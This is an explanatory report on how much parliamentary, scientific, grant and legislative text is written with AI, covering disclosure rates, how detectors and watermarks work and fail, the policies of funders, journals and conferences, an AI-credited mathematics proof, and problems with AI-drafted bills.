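The Economist estimated that AI writes about one word in ten spoken in UK parliamentary debates, according to *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian translation of its article. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged as much as 20% of what members said in Canada's House of Commons. Both figures are shares of the words spoken, so a few members who read out whole AI speeches could account for much of either share. Some Canadian members denied using AI to write their remarks, and others said it was useful for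 research.

### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,172 papers

Most scientific journals, unlike parliaments, have rules on AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, nearly all of which allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed help from AI with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

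He and Bu estimated actual use with the word-mixture method that Qian and colleagues used on grant abstracts. In the first quarter of 2025, the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies a share of about 17%. He and Bu loosely describe this as 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, but the method estimates how much AI wording a large group of papers contains and can't identify or count individual papers.

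Other features of the study make the gap look larger than it is. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form. Some authors may also have used AI only for light editing that they didn't think they had to report. But these explanations would have to account for a very large gap. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), which counts distinctive words, found signs of LLM use in up to 12% of papers from 2024. It also found that far fewer papers disclosed LLM use than showed signs of it, and reports evidence that some authors tried to conceal it.

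The most quoted result from He and Bu's preprint is that journals with and without a policy showed "no significant difference" in how fast AI use grew. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) applies this result to disclosure rates. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) applies it to the use of AI, which is closer to the preprint.

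This result is weak evidence that the policies failed, since a rule that permits AI use with disclosure gives authors little reason to use it less. A fairer test is whether the rules lead more authors to disclose. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, about what one would expect if policies had no effect and those journals published about 70% of the papers. But 76 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some papers probably went through review before their journal had one.

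### A conference where most authors disclosed

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found much higher rates at two computer science conferences. Statements about AI use appeared in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 papers they examined from EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference.

Leysen and colleagues note that ICLR told authors to disclose any use of LLMs and encouraged them to do so in a separate section of the paper. EMNLP let authors disclose it in a submission checklist. Asking each author directly may explain much of the difference from journals, where authors may not read a rule posted on a web page. However, computer scientists also use AI more openly than most researchers, and the conference papers are more recent. The conference figures also cover every use of AI, while He and Bu counted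 only help with writing.

Readers may learn little from disclosures even when the disclosure rate is high. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, but only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which can affect a paper's results. Authors may simply use AI for editing far more often. More worryingly, 95 submissions contained an identical three-paragraph statement, which said the LLM had played no part in the ideas or methods. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement may be true for some of these submissions, but readers can't learn what happened in a particular project from copied text.

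### How detectors work and what defeats them

The simplest detectors use word statistics. Suvanto and colleagues' classifier gives every word and pair of words a weight and adds them up:

score = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f is how often a word or pair appears in the text, w is its weight, and α is a constant. The classifier labels the text as LLM-written if the score is zero or more. Each weight starts at (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the number of times the word appears in the LLM training texts and b is the number in the human ones. For example, a word that appears 30 times in LLM texts and 10 times in human texts starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes.

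A reader can see which words produced the score. For example, "UK" counts towards a human author and "United Kingdom" towards an LLM. One LLM-written passage scored 13.6. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, and changing several more words lowered it to 2.9, which still counts as LLM-written. But when the researchers asked Gemini to make the passage sound more human, some of its versions scored slightly below zero, so a thorough rewrite can evade a detector that still works after a few words are changed.

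Word-frequency measures also go out of date. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for 68 words and phrases that LLMs tend to overuse. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UK Research and Innovation but was still rising at NIH. The declines may mean that scientists used LLMs less, but newer models may also use these words less, and applicants who have heard about the words may delete them. Naser concludes that the measure is not stable.

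Neural classifiers are AI models trained on many examples of human and AI text. They can learn patterns that word counts miss, but it is hard to tell why they flagged a particular text, which makes it difficult for an accused author to respond. They are less reliable on short or paraphrased texts, and on subjects, languages or LLMs missing from their training. He and Bu suggest that ZeroGPT, an online detector, mainly flags text with strong signs of AI and is less sensitive to light editing.

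A watermark is a hidden pattern that an LLM's provider builds into its output. In a common design, a secret rule uses each word to divide the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model slightly favours one of them. Anyone with the rule can then count the favoured words. In a 200-word passage without a watermark, about 100 words should come from the favoured groups. If 130 do, the excess is more than four standard deviations, and a count that high would occur by chance in only about one in 90,000 passages.

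Watermark detection can produce very few false alarms, but it depends on the model provider's cooperation. An author can use a model that doesn't watermark its text, or run an open model on their own computer and leave the watermark out. Rewriting the text, by hand or with another model, also weakens the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### How often a flag is right

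How often a detector's flags are right depends on how common AI-assisted text is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-assisted texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. A funder runs it on 1,000 proposals, of which 150 are AI-assisted. The detector flags 135 of those and about 8.5 of the other 850, so a flag is right about 94% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted, it flags nine of them and about ten of the 990 human-written proposals, so a flag is right only about 48% of the time.

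In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and a share b of AI-assisted texts,

P(AI-assisted | flagged) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The table keeps the sensitivity at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% of texts are AI-assisted | If 15% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 48% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 15% | 76% | 95% |

A Pangram spokesperson claims the lowest false-alarm rate in the table for the company's detector. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) relays the claim from the news outlet Semafor, which ran 310 guest columns from three leading American newspapers through Pangram. The detector labelled ten as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-generated. If the claimed rate is right and applies to such columns, false alarms would explain almost none of those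 results. But a rate measured on one kind of writing may not hold for another, such as grant applications by people writing in a second language.

Detectors also make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than others. He and Bu warn that detection can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. An overall false positive rate of 1% could therefore be close to zero for most applicants and much higher for some. Even at a uniform 1% rate with independent mistakes, an honest researcher who submitted 20 applications would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag. A funder that rejected every flagged proposal would eventually reject some from people who had nothing to disclose.

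An institution can demand stronger evidence before it flags a text. Suvanto and colleagues reduced false positives on the 2021 UK statements to nearly zero by ignoring paragraphs with borderline scores, but this left about 10% of the statements unclassified. Someone accusing a particular member of using AI needs this caution, but a parliament that only wants a rough estimate of how common AI drafting is does not, because it can estimate the number of false positives and subtract them from the total.

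### Whether people notice

People are usually poor at detecting AI text. Suvanto and colleagues cite experiments in which readers identified LLM text correctly 50% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also cite a study by Richter and Larsson in which readers correctly identified 67% of the human-written texts but only 32% of the LLM-written ones, which means they judged about two-thirds of the texts in each group to be human. The physicists on Liu and colleagues' panel did much better, perhaps because they knew that some of the research plans came from AI.

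In a 2020 experiment, two years before ChatGPT, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, according to their account in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote new letters based on the students' examples. Each email contained a student's letter or one of GPT-3's, chosen at random.

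*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Reply rates were nearly identical for gun control and health policy. The AI letters got slightly more replies on education, though that could be chance, and fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about four percentage points at most.

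A reply is only indirect evidence that an office thought a person had written the letter. Staff may answer any letter that names a current issue, and they ignored more than 80% of the human letters too. But if offices answered all letters they believed genuine at the same rate and never answered ones they thought fake, the gap in reply rates between human and AI letters would mean that they recognised only about one AI letter in nine.

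Some legislators later explained what had made them suspicious. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Others lacked any local detail, and legislators in very small districts could sometimes spot a false name. Today's models rarely mismatch name and gender, and a sender can easily add local details. Checking whether the constituent exists still works, because it doesn't depend on how the letter reads.

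### Wording and ideas

All these methods examine wording, so they can't show who had the idea. Suppose one applicant asks a chatbot for a research plan and writes the whole proposal alone. Another devises a plan without AI, writes the proposal in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it. A detector is likely to flag the second proposal and pass the first, so a funder that relied on it would question the applicant who came up with the plan without AI.

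He and Bu acknowledge a similar limit. Their method can't separate language polishing, which most journals permit, from text that an LLM generated, so they couldn't test whether a rule that permits only polishing prevents ghostwriting. The same limit applies to the parliamentary figures, because a flag on a Swedish motion doesn't show whether a chatbot proposed the policy or only helped the member word it.

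Evidence about where a proposal's ideas came from has to come from sources other than detectors, such as saved conversations, dated drafts and notes, or an interview in which the author explains the proposal's choices. None of these is conclusive, since an author can delete a conversation or study a chatbot's plan until they can defend it. In Porto Alegre, a good detector might have flagged the nearly unchanged justification, but it would have been less likely to flag the reworded article that contained ChatGPT's 30-day deadline. To find out where the deadline came from, a councillor would have had to ask Rosário.

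## Disclosure rules for grant applications and scientific papers

AI detectors can't show who had an idea, so funders and journals rely mainly on rules about how authors may use AI and what they must disclose. The rules differ because institutions disagree about why a proposal's origin matters.

### The NIH notice and the word "substantially"

On 30 July 2025, NIH announced in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (NIH, 2025) that it would not treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI had "substantially developed" it or any section of it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* adds that NIH won't consider such an application. The rule has applied since the deadline of 25 September 2025. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which deals with research misconduct, and meanwhile can disallow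 costs, suspend or end the grant, or withhold future awards.

NIH issued the notice because it had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It therefore also limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants.

The limit of six applications makes it much harder to win by submitting many weak proposals. If a panel wrongly passes 5% of weak proposals, the chance of getting at least one through falls from 87% with 40 submissions to 26% with six. But the limit can't reduce the total number of applications much, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024.

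The notice doesn't define "substantially". NIH lets applicants use AI in "limited aspects" to reduce administrative work, but many uses fall between filling in forms and writing the research plan. Among the abstracts that Qian and colleagues studied, those with signs of LLM use typically had an estimated 10% to 15% of their sentences modified. An applicant can't tell from the notice whether that is too much.

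It is also unclear whether "substantially developed" refers to the ideas or the prose. If a scientist works out a whole project alone and has a chatbot write it up, the idea is original, but AI substantially developed the sections. NIH says it will use detection technology to find violations, and this technology responds to the prose.

The rule was still in force in 2026. Northeastern University's *NIH Releases March 2026 NIHGPS Revision* (2026) lists AI guidelines and the application limit among the changes to NIH's main grant policy document. In May, NIH (2026) and ORI staff repeated the rule and advised researchers to describe clearly how they used AI to develop an application.

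That advice fits badly with the rule. Applicants who admit that a chatbot drafted their research plan give NIH grounds to reject it unread, while those who keep quiet still have a normal chance of funding. If that chance is 20% and the risk of exposure is 5%, silence is the worse choice only if an exposed applicant would lose more than four times the value of the grant. Losing all future NIH awards might well be that large a loss for a career scientist.

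It is less clear whether failing to disclose AI use is also misconduct. Misconduct generally means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the May guidance gives examples such as presenting invented references as real. Under the same guidance, copying substantial portions of text using AI tools without disclosure "could be plagiarism". But plagiarism usually means taking another person's words, and new sentences generated by a chatbot may not belong to anyone.

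### More applications than panels can discuss

Other funders besides NIH are under strain. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports a Research on Research Institute analysis, which found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142%. If a funder's budget stayed the same, a 20% success rate would fall to about 13% after a 57% rise in applications and to about 8% after a 142% rise.

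The share of applications that fell short of the quality threshold also dropped, from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the analysis in Nature, worry that panels will have to choose almost arbitrarily among large numbers of good proposals. They concede that nobody yet knows how much of the drop is due to AI, and some of it may have come before ChatGPT. If LLMs are the main cause, the higher scores may partly reflect weak plans that are now better written.

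Rees and Wilsdon call bans like NIH's "impossible to enforce". They want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the research team and its record. That would give panels better evidence of whether applicants can do the work, because a clear research plan now proves so little about their ability. But it would also favour established scientists over newcomers with no record.

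Applications to NIH have kept growing despite its limit of six per scientist a year. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), more than 35,000 applications were under review in September for the January 2027 funding round, before the small-business deadlines. The previous record was 33,640. NIH doesn't attribute the rise to AI, but the limit wouldn't stop a scientist from using AI to go from two applications a year to five.

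To cope, most NIH panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, instead of about half. Applications ranked in the middle third can still win funding without any discussion. Three assigned reviewers will critique each one, but if all three miss an invented figure, the rest of the panel won't have a chance to question it.

### Three ways for a funder to treat AI

Other funders are more permissive. *AI Usage in Proposals*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, quotes the rules of NASA's science directorate, which allows both chatbots and professional human writers. Applicants must cite any material that the team didn't produce. If AI contributed content, they must name the tool and its version and say when they used it and what it did. The citation rule also covers hired writers, so an applicant who can't afford one isn't singled out for using a chatbot.

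Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Reveals New Guidelines on Generative AI Use in Merit Review* reports that NSF encourages applicants to state to what extent they used generative AI. NSF's definition of misconduct, which the NIH guidance quotes, covers fabrication and plagiarism whether committed directly or through AI tools. In September 2023, UK Research and Innovation joined other British funders in a statement asking applicants to acknowledge AI use. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists' projects across Europe, said in December 2023 that applicants may use AI, like other outside help, but keep full responsibility as authors.

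| Approach | Funders | Why origin would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit substantial AI authorship | NIH | The funder wants to pay for the applicant's own ideas, however good an AI's might be |
| Ask for disclosure | NASA (required), NSF (encouraged), UK Research and Innovation (requested in 2023) | Origin is evidence that can help reviewers judge the proposal |
| Hold the applicant responsible | ERC (in 2023) | It matters little, provided that a person answers for the result |

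A prohibition makes sense if the grant is partly a reward for originality. It makes less sense if the funder mainly wants a disease cured, because the funder would have to reject a better plan just because an AI thought of it. If a rule only holds applicants responsible for errors, they have a reason to check their work, but a reviewer still can't tell whether an unsourced figure was checked. Disclosure can help the reviewer if it describes the checks.

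### Why journals refuse to list an AI as an author

Publishers agree more than funders do. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other organisations in scholarly publishing. None allowed an AI to be an author, and all held the human authors responsible for everything in a paper, including the parts an AI wrote. They exclude AI because an author has to answer for the work, and a chatbot can't respond to an accusation of fraud or bear the consequences. A declaration on AI in mathematics described by Leiden University (2026) takes the same view, treating AI as a tool, and asks researchers to disclose their tools, prompts and methods.

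Nine of the ten organisations required some form of disclosure. The tenth, the AI ethics conference AIES, banned LLM-generated text in 2025 except as experimental data. Li counts FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, among the nine, although its 2026 policy also prohibited LLM-generated text and allowed only disclosed help with grammar, fluency and formatting. For 2027, FAccT will permit generated text if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026), but it still won't accept an AI as an author.

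Keeping AI out of the author list can make the list misleading. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, imagines a professor who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The blog suggests that the student should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange for the professor to claim sole authorship. The journals' rules would still require the professor to do so, and readers would learn where half the work came from only if the paper disclosed it.

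### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper whose author line reads "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about Hilbert spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space important in physics. The question is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving points around such a space, must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operator that keeps no such part within itself.

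Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) relays the paper's account of how it was produced. An internal Claude model obtained the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper also includes an unusually precise acknowledgment that Claude had read a construction from a related OpenAI result nine days earlier.

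Anthropic had no reason to fear a disclosure penalty, since it sells Claude and a famous proof is good publicity. It had already announced a paper on prime numbers written by a research version of Claude, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. It posted the new paper on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where no editor could object to the author line. Those of Li's ten organisations that publish papers would have required human names instead, though the existing line better describes who found the proof.

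Readers can accept the result without trusting Claude. Anthropic published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild that passed three separate proof checkers.

In 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer to the problem, but withdrew it after someone found a gap within days. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a broader class of spaces, also claimed the opposite answer in 2023. Someone who knew only the names would have trusted Enflo over a chatbot. Now that the proof has been checked, that comparison is irrelevant, just as a person's authority is irrelevant once you can judge their argument directly.

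Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from its axioms, so a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem their paper claimed. For the invariant subspace proof, Go Check Yourself unpacked the definitions and confirmed that they match the original problem. Checking a statement like this takes expertise, but much less work than checking the whole proof.

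No comparable check exists for a research plan. A computer can't prove that a team will recruit 200 patients in a year, that its equipment will arrive on time, or that the question is worth three years of public money. Reviewers have to trust the applicant on some of this, so they have more reason to ask whether the applicant or a chatbot came up with the numbers.

Even when a proof is certain, its origin matters for credit. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* asks mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document how it solved the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about fluid flow), including the prompts and when they were given. That record would help settle who had the method first. The post also suggests that a result obtained just by telling an agent to "solve problem X" could be treated differently from original human work.

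### What authors have to disclose, and what they write

ICLR has one of the more detailed disclosure rules. For its 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must also answer questions about AI in the submission form. ICLR holds them responsible for the paper and may reject it without review if an LLM has introduced plagiarism or a substantial falsehood.

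| Authors must disclose using AI to | ICLR only recommends disclosing AI used to |
|---|---|
| Propose or refine hypotheses | Discover research topics or brainstorm |
| Design experiments or give feedback on them | Suggest experimental parameters |
| Generate synthetic data | Create or edit code |
| Interpret results | Draft parts of the paper |
| Assist with translation | Improve readability |

ICLR mostly requires disclosure where AI could affect the findings, which is sensible, but some of its distinctions are odd. Authors must disclose using a chatbot to translate a paper they wrote in Portuguese, but not using one to draft the introduction in English. They can also take a research topic from a chatbot without disclosing it, as long as the chatbot didn't help with the hypothesis.

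The paper template includes a sample statement with blanks for the tasks, along with a prompt to elaborate on how the authors reviewed the AI's work. One suggested answer is that two authors tested the code. Such detail is the most useful part for a reviewer because it describes a check and who did it. But authors can fill in the blanks without adding it, and 95 submissions to the previous year's conference shared an identical three-paragraph statement.

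Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes how a vaguer rule failed at SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Kretschmer, a member of the programme committee, was assigned 42 papers, of which at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. SODA's reviewers don't have to read past the first ten pages, and experts gave one of these papers positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance.

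Another group admitted that they had never read the paper they submitted. They had sent it in to see whether an LLM's paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments. SODA required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers the policy to have had so many gaps that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and only a few of those who complied gave enough detail to help.

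Kretschmer's essay has a better disclosure than most papers do. It names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists its uses, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human wrote all the text. A reader who doubts one of the historical examples knows that it may have come from an LLM. A blanket statement such as "We used AI" wouldn't tell the reader that, and it can make the author look worse than necessary. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) argues that such a statement raises the question of intellectual credit even when it doesn't apply, and recommends saying precisely what the tool did.

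### Whether disclosure rules harm honest authors

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure urgently. Li objects that they already tell authors what to disclose but don't tell reviewers how to interpret the disclosures. Of the ten organisations, only the publisher Wiley states that AI use "is not grounds for rejection", and reviewers may never see this because it is in the guidelines for authors. None has an appeal procedure for authors who think a disclosure counted against them. Li concludes that authors will learn to under-report. In a 2025 survey that Li cites, 17% of mid-career researchers admitted to having AI write part of a paper without disclosing it, and 47% were willing to do so.

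Li's documents show that the protection is missing, but not how often reviewers penalise anyone. The AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested penalised only authors who disclosed that AI had done most of the work. If human reviewers behave similarly, an author who discloses help with grammar is unlikely to be penalised, and the lack of protection mainly affects authors who relied on AI most heavily.

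Li would have every organisation tell its reviewers not to lower a score for disclosed AI use unless they can name a specific problem with the work. This is a good rule because it makes reviewers who distrust AI look for an error. But Li goes too far in also wanting reviewers to treat disclosure as a sign of integrity and not as a signal about the quality of the research. If authors disclose that an LLM labelled their data and that nobody checked the labels, their honesty is admirable, but they have also revealed a weakness in the study that a reviewer should be free to point out.

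Wiley protects authors in another way, by collecting disclosures in the cover letter, which only editors see. Li criticises this for keeping the information from everyone else. But it stops a prejudiced reviewer from acting on the disclosure, and an editor who sees an unchecked dataset can still ask about it. Wiley could also inform readers by publishing the statement with the accepted paper.

Protecting honest authors also depends on enforcing the rules against dishonest ones, and academics don't reliably follow AI rules even when they are the reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that assigned reviewers to different rules on LLM use. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents who had been forbidden to use an LLM said they had used one. Of those allowed limited help, 36.5% admitted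 to at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, so the true rates could be quite different.

Clearer rules would at least let authors check whether an article complies before they submit it. From 2027, law reviews that collect AI disclosures through the submission platform Scholastica will have to state which uses they permit and prohibit, according to Scholastica's *New Law Review AI Disclosure Feature*. An editor could still mark down an article for a permitted use, and the author would probably never know. A journal could test for this by withholding AI disclosures from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' scores.

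## Disclosure rules for legislation, government reports and regulation

A legislature can't reject a bill for breaking AI rules as easily as a journal can reject a paper, because voters elect members partly to propose laws. In the United States and Brazil, legislators can use AI to draft a bill without telling their colleagues. Existing rules mostly protect confidential data or limit what staff may do with a chatbot.

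### AI-drafted bills at the US House drafting office

The Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts bills for members of the US House of Representatives and checks text that others have written. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills drafted with Claude and ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, someone who has advised the office claims that fixing such a draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch.

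Small mistakes can change who benefits from a law. One person who works with the office described a bill that defined "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, called wrong references to existing statutes "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. That figure is from the office's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), and covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. The testimony doesn't attribute the rise to AI. Burke's 2026 testimony, which The Next Web also reports, covers 13 months, and subtracting the first 60 days gives a very different result.

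| Requests to the office | Congress that began in 2023 | Congress that began in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |

After the first two months, the office received fewer requests than in the same period of the previous Congress. If chatbots had caused the early surge, it should have continued as more staff began using them. A new president took office that January, which may have led members to submit requests early.

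The longer rise in legislation also began before ChatGPT. Members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–16, 9,709 in 2021–22 and 10,564 in 2023–24, so almost four-fifths of the increase came before chatbots could have had much effect. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traces the loss of expertise back further. Until the mid-1990s, the House tax committee settled policy through discussion, and expert drafters questioned its staff closely before writing legal text. The committee then started requiring the legal text before it met to amend a bill.

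None of this refutes the complaint about AI drafts, because a count of requests doesn't measure how long each one takes. In March 2026 Burke wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that outside text often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. That is mainly a forecast. The office also has 59% more attorneys than it did three Congresses ago, but their average experience has fallen by 22%.

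Some bills no longer get a legal review from the attorneys. To reduce its backlog, the office created a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text. This made sense when those clients had probably paid a lawyer to write the draft, but now a chatbot may have written it, and the office cannot tell from the request.

The best-known case in Congress came to light only because a staff member failed to delete one line. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". The staff member had pasted in the chatbot's answer, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Luna replied that most staff use AI and that it had not been used to write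 the amendment itself. The summary broke no House rule.

### Policy choices that nobody made

Rafael Silveira e Silva, who advises the Brazilian Senate on legislation, studied what goes wrong when legislators use chatbots without rules or expert review. *Fluência sem compreensão* ("Fluency without comprehension") (2026) ranks three problems from least to most serious. It gives the author's view, not the Senate's.

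The least serious problem is that a bill can contain a policy choice that nobody made. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill to help a group of taxpayers. The chatbot has to write "deduction", "credit", "exclusion" or "grant", and it will tend to use whichever word is most common in similar texts. A deduction of 1,000 reais saves 275 reais for someone who pays tax at 27.5%, but only 75 for someone who pays 7.5%. Giving each of them a credit of 175 reais would cost the treasury the same total but benefit them equally.

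The word also determines which checks apply. In Brazil, a tax benefit requires an estimate of the lost revenue, while a grant appears in the budget and auditors examine it every year. A poorly chosen word can therefore exempt a bill from the check that would have revealed the mistake.

Chatbots may also treat deliberate vagueness in a law as a gap and fill it. Lawmakers sometimes leave a phrase vague so that courts can apply it to cases nobody has foreseen.

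Lobbyists' drafts have always contained choices that the sponsor didn't notice, but Silveira e Silva argues that such choices are harder to catch in a chatbot's draft. A reviewer who knows that a trade association wrote a bill can ask how the association benefits, but has no such obvious question to ask about a chatbot's draft. Sponsors also know when a text came from a lobbyist, while people who prompt a chatbot may feel that they wrote the result themselves.

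These choices tend to be made in definitions and other clauses that politicians leave to lawyers. The lawyers check whether the clause is well drafted, and it usually is. Silveira e Silva wants them to ask instead whom the clause leaves out and who decided to exclude those people.

### Amendments to wording that no longer exists

The second problem is that a bill may not fit the law it changes. Brazilian drafting rules require a bill that amends an article to reproduce the article in full. A chatbot may reproduce an old version, and the bill, if passed, will then undo later changes that nobody meant to touch. The bill will still look correct because it follows the drafting rule.

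Silveira e Silva cites an experiment by Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, who asked LLMs 312 questions about German statutes. Without outside sources, the models reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but their legal reasoning was never correct, and they rarely expressed doubt. Some questions depended on amendments passed after the models' training. When the researchers let the models search only the versions of the statutes in force on the relevant date, the share of answers that applied the right wording rose from 5–14% to about 70%.

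Much of this checking doesn't need an LLM. Silveira e Silva lists eight common defects. Software connected to an official database of laws could find four of them, such as a reference to a repealed article or a section number already in use, and raise an alert for two more. The last two, which include a conflict with a general law that the bill never mentions, need a lawyer.

The House drafting office has a tool called the Comparative Print Suite that shows how a bill would change existing law. It returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence, whereas a chatbot would probably produce a plausible guess.

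### Sponsors who don't understand their own bills

Silveira e Silva considers the third problem the most serious because it weakens the people who would otherwise correct the first two. Reviewers are less suspicious of a chatbot's fluent draft than of clumsy text. Sponsors miss the understanding that comes from working on the draft, so they may be unable to answer an objection or to tell an amendment that improves the bill from one that ruins it.

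Burke's 2025 testimony supports part of this, describing drafting sessions as the main way the House office teaches congressional staff to judge whether a bill achieves its aim. A staff member who sends in a finished text and asks only for formatting misses that training. Future reviewers may also be less able to spot errors if they have spent their careers correcting chatbots' drafts and seldom written their own.

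The ranking is reasonable if the loss of understanding is real, but the evidence for that loss is indirect. Silveira e Silva relies on research into how people trust automated systems, including maze-solving experiments, and cites no measurement of how well legislators understand AI-drafted bills. Many sponsors probably understood little of their bills when lobbyists drafted them.

Amendments may strain reviewers more than bills do. In September 2015, opposition senators in Italy filed more than 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform in one day, using an algorithm that made tiny changes to a single text. The Senate's president ruled almost all of them inadmissible. Separate software that groups amendments by meaning helped staff sort them in three working days. An LLM could now disguise such copies by rewording them, as it could with mass public comments.

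### A duty to declare AI use

Silveira e Silva's main proposal is to require a declaration of AI use in the justification of every bill and amendment, and in a searchable public record. The declaration would distinguish using AI to draft the legal text from using it for research or spell-checking. Each chamber would also publish a list of the AI systems it uses. Silveira e Silva would not ban AI drafting, because nobody could enforce a ban on a free tool that people use in private.

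Expert staff would then review any bill whose sponsor declared that AI had written the legal text or made choices of substance. They would do this before the bill went to committee, while changing it was still politically easy. The study sets four conditions for a useful review:

- The reviewers know the subject, and not just drafting technique.
- They have enough time.
- They record what they checked and changed.
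- The sponsor can still correct the text, and the record shows how they responded.

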